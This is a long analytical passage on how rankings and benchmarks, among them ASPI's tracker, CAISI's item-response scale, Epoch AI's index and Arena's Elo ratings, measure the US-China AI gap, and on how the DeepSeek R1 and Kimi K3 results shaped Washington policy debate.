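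How much Chinese policy changed is also in doubt. In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), Alastair Iain Johnston examined seven episodes from late 2009 and 2010 and found that most were less new, or less assertive, than journalists had claimed. China's anger over American arms sales to Taiwan, for instance, followed a familiar pattern. The main exception was the South China Sea, where China was partly responding to others. In May 2009, as a United Nations deadline for seabed claims approached, Malaysia and Vietnam submitted a joint claim, and China objected the next day with a map of its own.

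The evidence fits a weaker version of the argument. The financial crisis and the GDP figures probably made Chinese leaders more confident, and in some disputes they acted on that confidence. The comprehensive scores look more like an expression of it than a cause. Yarhi-Milo found that Western leaders similarly paid more attention to striking events than to their analysts' totals.

### Counting highly cited research

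Technology rankings have had a larger audience outside China. The best known is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that gets much of its money from the Australian government. The US State Department helped pay for the first edition.

ASPI's researchers choose a list of technologies, from batteries to machine learning, and search a database for papers on each. They keep the most-cited 10 per cent and work out each country's share of those papers over five years. They divide the credit for a paper among its authors, so a paper with three authors in China and one in the United States counts as 0.75 for China and 0.25 for the United States. The country with the largest share leads in that technology.

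| Edition and period | Technologies | China leads | United States leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, for 2003–2007 | 64 | 3 | 60 |
| March 2023, for 2018–2022 | 44 | 37 | 7 |
| August 2024, for 2019–2023 | 64 | 57 | 7 |
| December 2025, for 2020–2024 | 74 | 66 | 8 |

Counting leads in this way hides their size. Suppose that in nine technologies China has 26 per cent of the best papers and the United States 25, while in a tenth the United States has 60 per cent and China 10. China leads in nine of the ten, although the average American share is higher, at 28.5 per cent to China's 24.4. Kitchen advises analysts to ask whether an advantage in a particular field comes from rank, the size of the gap or distance from the leader. ASPI partly addresses this with a second measure, which rates the risk of monopoly as high when one country has at least eight of the ten leading institutions and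 three times the share of the next country. In 2024, China met that test in 24 of the 64 technologies, which is much more worrying than a lead of one point.

Citation counts may favour China. In *Paper Tiger? Chinese Science and Home Bias in Citations*, the economists Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay find that scientists everywhere tend to cite their compatriots, and that scientists in China do so most. Correcting for this bias puts China fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. This result covers science as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of China's 66 leads in ASPI's ranking would survive the same correction, though the largest probably would.

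Paper counts are also a poor measure of what a country can build, particularly in AI. The leading American companies stopped publishing the details of their best models years ago, so the methods they keep secret don't count toward America's share. A Chinese university paper can count toward China's share even if nobody ever uses it.

Members of the US Congress have quoted the tracker's totals to argue for larger research budgets and tighter controls on technology exports. Using the totals to argue for research budgets is reasonable, because the tracker measures research. They offer less support for export controls, which depend on America being ahead in something that China needs to buy. If China really led in 66 of 74 technologies, it might have little need to buy American technology.

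### AI rankings of whole countries

In March 2018, four months after Eric Schmidt predicted that China would catch up in AI by 2020, Jeffrey Ding of Oxford University published a much lower estimate in his report *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. The report's AI Potential Index has four drivers. Ding measured each by one or more shares of a world total and averaged the results.

| Driver | One of the measures used | China | United States |
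|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of the semiconductor market | 4% | 50% |
| Data | Share of mobile phone users | 20% | 5.5% |
| Research | Share of AI experts | 13% | 26% |
| Business | Share of AI companies | 23% | 42% |
| **Index** | | **17** | **33** |

China was ahead only in data, and the index depended on the belief that a country with more phone users would have better AI. That belief was common in 2018 but is less plausible now, because developers train language models mostly on text from the internet, which companies in any country can collect. If Ding had left data out, the American lead would have been about 2.6 to one instead of about two to one.

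An index of potential should be judged by what happened later. Ding was right that China would not overtake America by 2020 and right to stress chips, which became China's main constraint after the United States restricted chip exports in 2022. But although China scored only half as high as America on potential, by 2026 it had produced models that were almost level with America's, according to Stanford's survey. The low score for resources was a poor guide to what skilled engineers could do with them.

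A Chinese index also ranks the United States first and China second in its published editions. The Global AI Innovation Index, published by the science ministry's Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China with Peking University, compares 46 countries on infrastructure, resources, research, industry and international cooperation. The two governments therefore have something close to an agreed measurement, which Blainey thought would favour peace. But they agree only about the order, and second place can be used in Beijing to argue for more spending.

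Western composites also rank the United States above China. In 2024 the Global AI Index of Tortoise Media, a British news organisation, gave the United States 100 points and China 54. A Stanford ranking of countries' AI strength, published in late 2025, gave them 79 and 37. China's score is about half of America's in both, as it was in Ding's index (33 to 17). These scores cannot show whether the gap has changed since 2018, because the three indices have different components and Tortoise sets the leader at 100 by definition.

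ASPI and Harvard University's Belfer Center disagree more sharply. The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (2025) puts the United States ahead in all five of its sectors: AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. It gives semiconductors 35 per cent of the weight and quantum technology 5 per cent, while ASPI weights every technology equally and counts only research. A senator and a White House official could each cite a respected institute for opposite claims about who leads in technology.

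### Papers, patents, investment and chips

The individual measures in these rankings conflict just as much. The figures below for papers, patents and investment come from Stanford's 2025 survey.

| What analysts count | Leader | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, 2023 | China | China 23%, United States 9% |
| The 100 most cited AI papers, 2023 | United States | United States 50, China 34 |
| AI patents granted, 2023 | China | China 70%, United States 14% |
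| Private investment in AI, 2024 | United States | United States $109 billion, China $9 billion |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan | about 90% |
| Known large AI computing sites, March 2025 | United States | United States 75%, China 15% |

Even in research alone, the leading country changes depending on whether analysts count every paper or only the most influential. Patent counts are also hard to interpret, because a patent shows that someone claimed an invention, not that anyone uses it. Chinese local governments also paid companies and universities for years to file patents.

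Comparisons of private investment err in the other direction, understating China's effort. They leave out Chinese state funds and convert spending at market exchange rates, which undervalues the work of lower-paid Chinese engineers. The CIA's dollar comparisons, by contrast, overvalued Soviet soldiers.

Computing capacity is a more direct measure of AI capability, because developers need it to train and run models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

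That figure compares two buildings, but a newspaper could easily report it as a comparison of two countries. In the table, China's share of known large sites is a fifth of America's, about three times what Epoch AI's 7 per cent would suggest. The table's data are more than a year older and cover only a minority of the world's AI computing, so neither figure is conclusive. The largest single site affects who can train the biggest model soonest, while the national total affects how many people and companies can use AI at once.

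JPMorgan Chase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that no single metric can capture the competition between the United States and China, and compares them in seven areas instead. The bank's analysts find the United States clearly ahead in hardware and finance, and China ahead in energy. They also think the United States is betting on having the most capable models, while China is betting on spreading cheaper ones through its economy and abroad. Chips and capital are the figures to watch if the American bet is right, but the numbers of factories and foreign customers would matter more if the Chinese one is. An American official who looks only at chips may therefore feel safe while Beijing thinks it is winning.

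JPMorgan Chase bases its scorecard on its analysts' judgement and still gives an overall verdict that America has a meaningful but fragile lead. Its most useful observation is that the areas depend on one another, because a shortage of energy limits how many chips a country can run. A weighted sum can't show this. Suppose one country has chips for ten data centres and power for three, while another has chips and power for five. Adding the two inputs puts the first country ahead 13 to 10, even though it can run only three data centres and the second can run five.

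## How AI capability indices are built and why they disagree about China

Papers, patents and chips are measures of what a country puts into AI, but claims that China is some number of months or per cent behind usually come from scores for the models themselves. The four most important sources of these scores here are CAISI's evaluations, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the user votes used in Stanford's survey. Stanford reports that the gap has closed, while CAISI puts China eight months behind. These and the other estimates differ mostly because each organisation builds its figure differently.

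### CAISI's exam for AI models

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study China's most advanced models and publish evaluations of them. It must also assess the state of the international competition, how widely people use foreign AI, and what security weaknesses an adversary's models might introduce.

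CAISI's first evaluation under the plan, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In December it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, this time giving a score for each benchmark but no overall capability figure. Kimi K2 Thinking slightly beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93.1 per cent to 91.8) but did much worse on a test of cyber skills (40.0 per cent to 73.5). Readers had to decide which test mattered to judge how far behind the model was.

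For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, CAISI used a single scale. The method, item response theory, comes from the study of exams. Examiners who have many students and many questions can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. CAISI treats the AI models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

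σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's capability. CAISI's analysts found the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. They weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field.

On CAISI's published scale, 400 points stand for ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points:

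ratio of the odds = 10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

How much that matters depends on the task.

| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

A user would hardly notice the difference on easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 succeeds more often than not on tasks that usually defeat DeepSeek's model. The gap also looks smaller on most individual benchmarks. On one cyber benchmark, DeepSeek's model solved 32 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent, only about a fivefold difference in odds. A benchmark usually includes some tasks that both models solve and some that neither does, so averaging over all of them narrows the gap between their scores.

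To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an older American model with a similar score. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The formula gives each model a single capability score across all kinds of task. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well, but it works best for models that are about equally good at everything. DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but trailed far behind on cyber skills, so its score of 800 falls between its level in mathematics and its lower level in cyber skills.

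### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, the research group that estimated the size of Huawei's data centre, uses a related method. It combines results from many benchmarks and estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope, which is how sharply scores rise as models become more capable.

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well, so it has more influence on their scores. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and a model can get a score without being run on every benchmark. But the choice of benchmarks still in effect weights the index. If most of the available tests cover coding and mathematics, the index will mostly measure ability in those two subjects.

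The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At that rate, one point represents about 26 days of progress.

To measure China's lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on each day and finds the last date on which the leading American model scored no higher, ignoring differences of less than a point. It then averages these lags. From 2023 until about the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

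Epoch AI also publishes a margin of error for most models. It gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 147.5 to 151.2. That interval covers more than three months of progress at the frontier, so one score isn't enough to tell reliably whether a model is six or eight months behind. Scores also change when Epoch AI updates its data. The earlier DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.5 between two versions of the data, equivalent to about seven weeks of frontier progress, although the model itself had not changed.

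The central estimate for V4 Pro is still informative. It is within a point of GPT-5's, and CAISI also matched the two models using its own set of tests.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that runs from 0 to 100. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article about a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes the early 2026 index as a weighted average of ten evaluations focused on economically useful work. The index's builders chose the weights, as is usual for a composite index.

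In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) objects to those weights. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the total in July 2026, and the index did not adjust for how hard each test was. The blogger concludes that the index measures everyday usefulness rather than general capability. That makes it a good guide for a company choosing a model for its programmers, but a weaker one for a government judging a rival's most advanced abilities.

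The index has also changed over time. In February, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 50 and the leading American model in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 53. By late November the best Chinese model was Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and the best American one was Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In between, Artificial Analysis changed its method and added tests, including one of how often a model makes things up, on which Chinese models did less well. The top Chinese score therefore fell even though Chinese models had not got worse. American companies also released much stronger models. Artificial Analysis would have to score the new models by the old method to show how much each cause widened the gap.

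### Arena's votes and Stanford's 2.7 per cent

Arena, the website behind Stanford's figure, turns people's votes between pairs of answers into ratings in Elo points, a unit that comes from chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(A − B) ÷ 400))

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rating, 1,503, a figure that Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) confirms. The Next Web (2026) gives 1,464 for the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0. The 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 per cent of comparisons.

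Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) described this as a lead of "just 2.7%", which is 39 divided by 1,464. The percentage has little meaning, because Elo ratings have an arbitrary zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any of its predictions.

| Ratings of the two models | Lead in points | Lead in per cent | Leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,503 and 1,464, as published | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
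| 503 and 464 | 39 | 8.4% | 56% |
| 2,503 and 2,464 | 39 | 1.6% | 56% |

Similarly, a day at 20°C isn't twice as warm as a day at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. Dividing by a rating also makes it easy to mix units. The Next Web compared the 2.7 per cent with benchmark gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points from May 2023, whereas those gaps are differences in the share of questions answered correctly.

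Stanford's broader claim, that the gap on Arena has nearly closed, is easier to defend. In May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune. A 300-point lead means winning about 85 per cent of comparisons, so a fall to 56 per cent is a large change.

But Arena measures which answer people prefer, and many of their questions are probably easy enough for either model. When both answers are right, voters choose on clarity or style. A 400-point lead means tenfold odds on both Arena's scale and CAISI's, but CAISI's are the odds of solving a task rather than winning a vote. On CAISI's scale, Claude Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that came out after Stanford's March comparison. Two models can therefore perform almost equally well in conversation but differ widely on difficult tasks.

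### The estimates side by side

Investors often see another figure, from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, which reports China's shortfall in per cent. In July 2026 it put the gap at 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October it reported 3 per cent. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores behind that figure. On a benchmark called LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

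In July, CAISI's newer *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That implies a lag of about six months, though CAISI did not state one.

| Date | Source | China's lag or shortfall | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Best Chinese and American models |
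| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | 2.7% | Arena ratings |
| May 2026 | CAISI | 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier |
| July 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months, implied | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 |
| May, June and September 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 9%, 6% and 3% | Benchmark scores |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | 47 points to 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 |
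| November 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 |

Recent estimates of China's lag in months are fairly consistent, at six to eight. Tom's Hardware also suggests that tighter American restrictions could lengthen the lag to nine months. The percentages vary much more. An October estimate put China 3 per cent behind, the smallest gap on record, but less than two months later the Artificial Analysis scores put the best Chinese model 28 per cent below the best American one. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the 3 per cent figure within four days of its publication.

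### Which tests count

DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro suggested that it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI tested the same model and found a lag of about eight months.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 74% |
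| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, held-out | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, held-out | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The models are close on the first four benchmarks, but GPT-5.5 is far ahead on the last three. Two of those three are held-out, so developers could not have trained their models on the tasks. Part of the explanation may be that DeepSeek's model had learned the answers to the public tests, but the widest gap is on the hacking challenges, which are also public. DeepSeek's report did not feature any of the three. A developer that chooses its own tests will tend to choose those on which its model does well, even if it has trained the model honestly.

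An examiner could distinguish between the two explanations by writing new questions for a public benchmark, as hard as the old ones, and checking whether a model scores lower on them.

The same thing happened with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Claude Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old. CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than both. It also did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on that benchmark (42 per cent against 44), although CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

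Mathematics has the opposite problem, since every model in CAISI's July table scored at least 95 per cent on all three benchmarks, which use questions at the level of school competitions. Scores that close to the maximum can't show which model is ahead. By July CAISI had also dropped abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek had done badly in May, and added a demanding new cyber test. Part of the change from eight months to six could therefore come from the tests, so the two figures should not be treated as points on one trend.

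### Per cent and months

The percentages are hard to interpret even when the scale has a true zero, as LiveBench's does. DeepSeek's 81.1 is about 3 per cent lower than Anthropic's 83.4, but if the scores are read as shares of correct answers, DeepSeek's model made 14 per cent more mistakes.

The gap between two models' percentage scores also shrinks as a test becomes too easy for them. If a Chinese model always stayed 200 points behind an American one on CAISI's scale while both improved, their percentage scores on a given test would still eventually converge near 100%.

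| American model's score | Chinese model's score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 52% |
| 95% | 86% | 10% |
| 99% | 97% | 2% |

A newspaper could report a record-low gap every few months even if the follower had made up no ground. This can't fully explain Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, since the best score on LiveBench was only 83.4. Chinese models probably did catch up on that benchmark, but only three of its top 15 models were Chinese, and Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst warned that such rankings shift.

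A gap in months is easier to understand than one in points, but it depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI put the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in the first five months of 2026 at eight points. At the current pace of 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress. At the pace of models without long reasoning, six points a year, the same gap would have been 16 months. If American companies slowed down, China's lag in months could grow even as the gap in points shrank.

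To make this calculation, an analyst must also choose what to compare. American companies release models at irregular intervals, so their scores seldom match a Chinese model's exactly. GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch AI's index. The top American score was 150.3 in October 2025 and rose to 153.1 in November. An analyst can measure the lag from either month, or draw a line through the American scores and find when it reached 152.0.

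| How to measure GLM-5.2's lag | Result |
|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim about coding | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| CAISI's nearest match, GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's scores, from the first American leader above it | 7 months |
| Epoch AI's scores, from the last American leader below it | 8 months |
| Epoch AI's scores, from the fitted trend | Almost 9 months |

A fitted line is less sensitive to when companies happen to release models, so it is better for judging the long run, but it is slower to show a real change, such as a Chinese model that breaks away from the earlier pattern. The choice of index can matter more than the choice of method. For Kimi K3, the model scaling01 set out to place, the lag measured using the nearest models was about one and a half months on the Artificial Analysis index and about five on Epoch AI's. With fitted trends, the lags were about three and six months.

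The measured lag also depends on the statistical standard. Epoch AI's study of open-weight models counted one as having caught up if, given the errors in the scores, there was at least a 5 per cent chance that it was the better model. The lag was four months under that generous rule, and six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. A government considering a slowdown needs to know how long China will take to reach the present American level, which can be very different. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 later projected that Chinese models would match it about 11 months after its launch, with a range from under nine months to more than 14. Kimi K3's lag on the equivalent backward-looking measure was six months.

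The distinction matters because people already talk about using the lead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, arguing that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. A backward lag of six months is a poor guide to how long a pause would be safe. The forward lag is more relevant, but it depends on a forecast, and a pause could change that forecast by giving Chinese companies fewer new American models to learn from.

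### Which models count

Several of the estimates are about open-weight models, although headlines often present them as estimates about China. Open-weight models and Chinese models overlap heavily, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight while the leading American models have been closed. But American and European companies also release open-weight models, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

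CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai models and ran them on its own servers, which it can do only when a company releases the weights. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had scored 153.6 on Epoch AI's index a month before GLM-5.2 appeared, and GLM-5.2 scored lower. Epoch AI lists an earlier model in the Qwen series as available only as an online service. Qwen3.7-Max was between five and six months behind the nearest American leaders, while GLM-5.2 was seven or eight months behind. An evaluator that tests only models it can download may therefore overstate China's lag.

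Unreleased models could instead make the real lag longer than the public one. Anthropic's staff began using a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A lag measured between public models leaves out those six weeks. If American companies hold their best models back for three months and Chinese companies release theirs after one, the real lag is two months longer than the public one. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may understate the gap between open and closed models. The other is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones.

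The size of this error is unknown because outsiders can't see when either side finished training. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, some of which could be good. But the leading American companies had stronger reasons to delay releases in 2026, since they worried about misuse of their models and about how the government would react.

### An examiner with an interest in the result

CAISI is a US government agency evaluating the models of a US competitor. Its parent institute gives it a role in advancing American leadership in AI, and officials have used its results to promote American AI. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A Chinese reader has good reason to ask whether the agency could have published the opposite finding.

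CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have dropped a test because DeepSeek did well on it. The original selection could still have been unfair, since an agency that already knew where Chinese models were weak could have chosen tests in those fields.

The way CAISI ran the tests is more reassuring. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check for errors. For GLM-5.2 it used Z.ai's own instructions on the mathematics tests, because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without them. It has also published findings that favour China, reporting in May that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

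Other choices helped the American side. For the July tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models without some of their outer safeguards, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is reasonable for measuring the most a model can do, but ordinary customers can't get those versions. CAISI also set the same limit on how much text each model could process, which disadvantages models that need longer to reason.

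The held-out tests are a harder problem, because keeping PortBench secret stops developers from training on it but also stops DeepSeek from checking the questions or the marking. CAISI ran its cyber tests of Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, but a check by an American ally is unlikely to satisfy Beijing. Epoch AI, a private group with no mandate to promote American leadership, provides better support. It places V4 Pro similarly, and anyone can download its scores and repeat the calculation. This agreement makes it unlikely that CAISI invented the lag, though bias could still have added a month or two that the margins of error would hide.

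### Military use

None of the four measures includes a military task. CAISI's July benchmarks cover school mathematics, science questions, repairs to open-source software, the rewriting of small programs and several kinds of hacking. They don't test finding ships, planning supplies or controlling drones. Arena's votes are even less related to military use.

Of the skills tested, cyber skills come closest to military use, and Chinese models lagged less there. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber capability of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. But one of CAISI's main cyber tests uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, while armed forces also have to break into systems whose flaws nobody has published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that the simulated company network used in testing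 had no active defenders and that attackers were not penalized for setting off alarms.

China's military use of AI depends on access to models and chips as well as on how capable the models are. Its armed forces can adapt any open-weight model, Chinese or foreign, to their own data, and the result may perform quite differently from the public version. The number of copies they can run depends on their supply of chips, which no index of model capability includes.

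Armed forces also take time to adopt software. If a military needs three years to test a system and train people to use it, the difference between a six-month and an eight-month lag has little effect on what it can do in a war next year. But a few months could matter a great deal in hacking, where a small team can start using a new model within days.

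## DeepSeek and Kimi K3: how leaderboard results entered policy

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both Chinese models came close to the best American ones, and within days of each release people in Washington were arguing over what it meant for policy.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term. The company reported that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a school mathematics competition, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1, and 71.5 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against 75.7 for o1. Public alarm began about a week later. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded on Apple's store, and the investor Marc Andreessen called the release "AI's Sputnik moment", according to Interos' *China's AI Race*. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent.

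Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it showed that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump had cancelled the order on the day R1 came out, so the model could not have caused that decision. Howard Lutnick, soon to be commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had stolen American technology.

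Daniel Remler, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the government testing centre now called CAISI examined R1 within a week of its release. The results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. Meanwhile, the public debate relied largely on DeepSeek's own scores.

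### Kimi K3's first week

Moonshot released K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026. The company said K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but the model entered Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which covers the parts of websites and apps that users see, in first place. ANI's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that K3 scored 1,679 points, led in six of seven categories and ranked 17 places above Moonshot's previous model. K3 also came third on the Artificial Analysis index with 57 points, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026).

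On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that K3 had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability. But a second Axios article, *China just erased America's AI lead*, declared that America's "commanding lead" was gone and contrasted K3's results with CAISI's estimate from that spring of an eight-month gap. The two were hardly comparable, since CAISI's estimate came from tests of another company's model and Arena's ranking came from votes. The same article said that K3 had caught up with the American frontier of "just weeks ago" and that OpenAI and Anthropic had newer systems on the way, so by its own account America still had a lead.

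Experts disagreed about how much the ranking meant. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said K3 might be the biggest release of the year, while the analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an overreaction much like the one to DeepSeek, according to AP's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026). In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic's co-founder Clark (2026) accepted that Chinese companies were closing the gap but saw signs that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. Angelopoulos and Clark both had a stake in the matter, since one runs the ranking and the other's company had just lost first place in it.

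On Friday Sacks, who now co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, called the Arena result "concerning". He blamed bans on new data centres, state regulations and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* suggested that he was answering Anthropic, which five weeks earlier had proposed letting the government block models that failed independent safety tests. That proposal was too recent to explain why K3 had done so well. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported that Sacks had already warned in June, when he still put the American lead at six to nine months, that overreacting to AI's dangers could hand the technology to China.

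By the following Wednesday, the *South China Morning Post* was reporting in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) that the lead had apparently shrunk "from months to weeks". Chow based this on K3 and a new model from Alibaba, which owns the newspaper. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

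### The joint cyber assessment

On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a preliminary assessment of K3's hacking ability. The scores below come from the two agencies and from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on an exploit benchmark | 32% | 24% | 76% |
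| Tasks in which the model took full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | not given | 6 or 7 |

K3 was clearly behind, but the assessment was narrow. The two agencies estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. They did not test coding, mathematics or science. Cyber was one of K3's worst skills, whereas Arena had measured one of its best.

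Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, cited the assessment as evidence that American models still led. They probably did, since Artificial Analysis also ranked two American models above K3, but two hacking tests were weak support for such a general claim. InternetUA's *The Kimi Panic Must Stop* (2026) reports that Sacks then called for an end to the panic over Kimi. He said that American models were ahead, with an even wider lead if one counted unreleased models, and that Trump's light regulation was working.

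Sacks was now arguing against new rules on the grounds that the lead was secure, six days after he had argued against them on the grounds that it was in danger. Someone could consistently hold both positions by believing that light regulation had created the lead and that new rules would destroy it. But in that case his recommendation did not depend on how large the lead was.

The Commerce Department can also influence the debate by deciding what CAISI publishes. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick why CAISI had reportedly been blocked from releasing some assessments (Khanna 2026). The K3 results came out a week after the model, while the R1 results took months. Remler blames indecision for the R1 delay, and CAISI had a British partner for K3, so the difference doesn't prove that officials publish only good news. But readers can't tell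 what any unpublished assessments show about the American lead.

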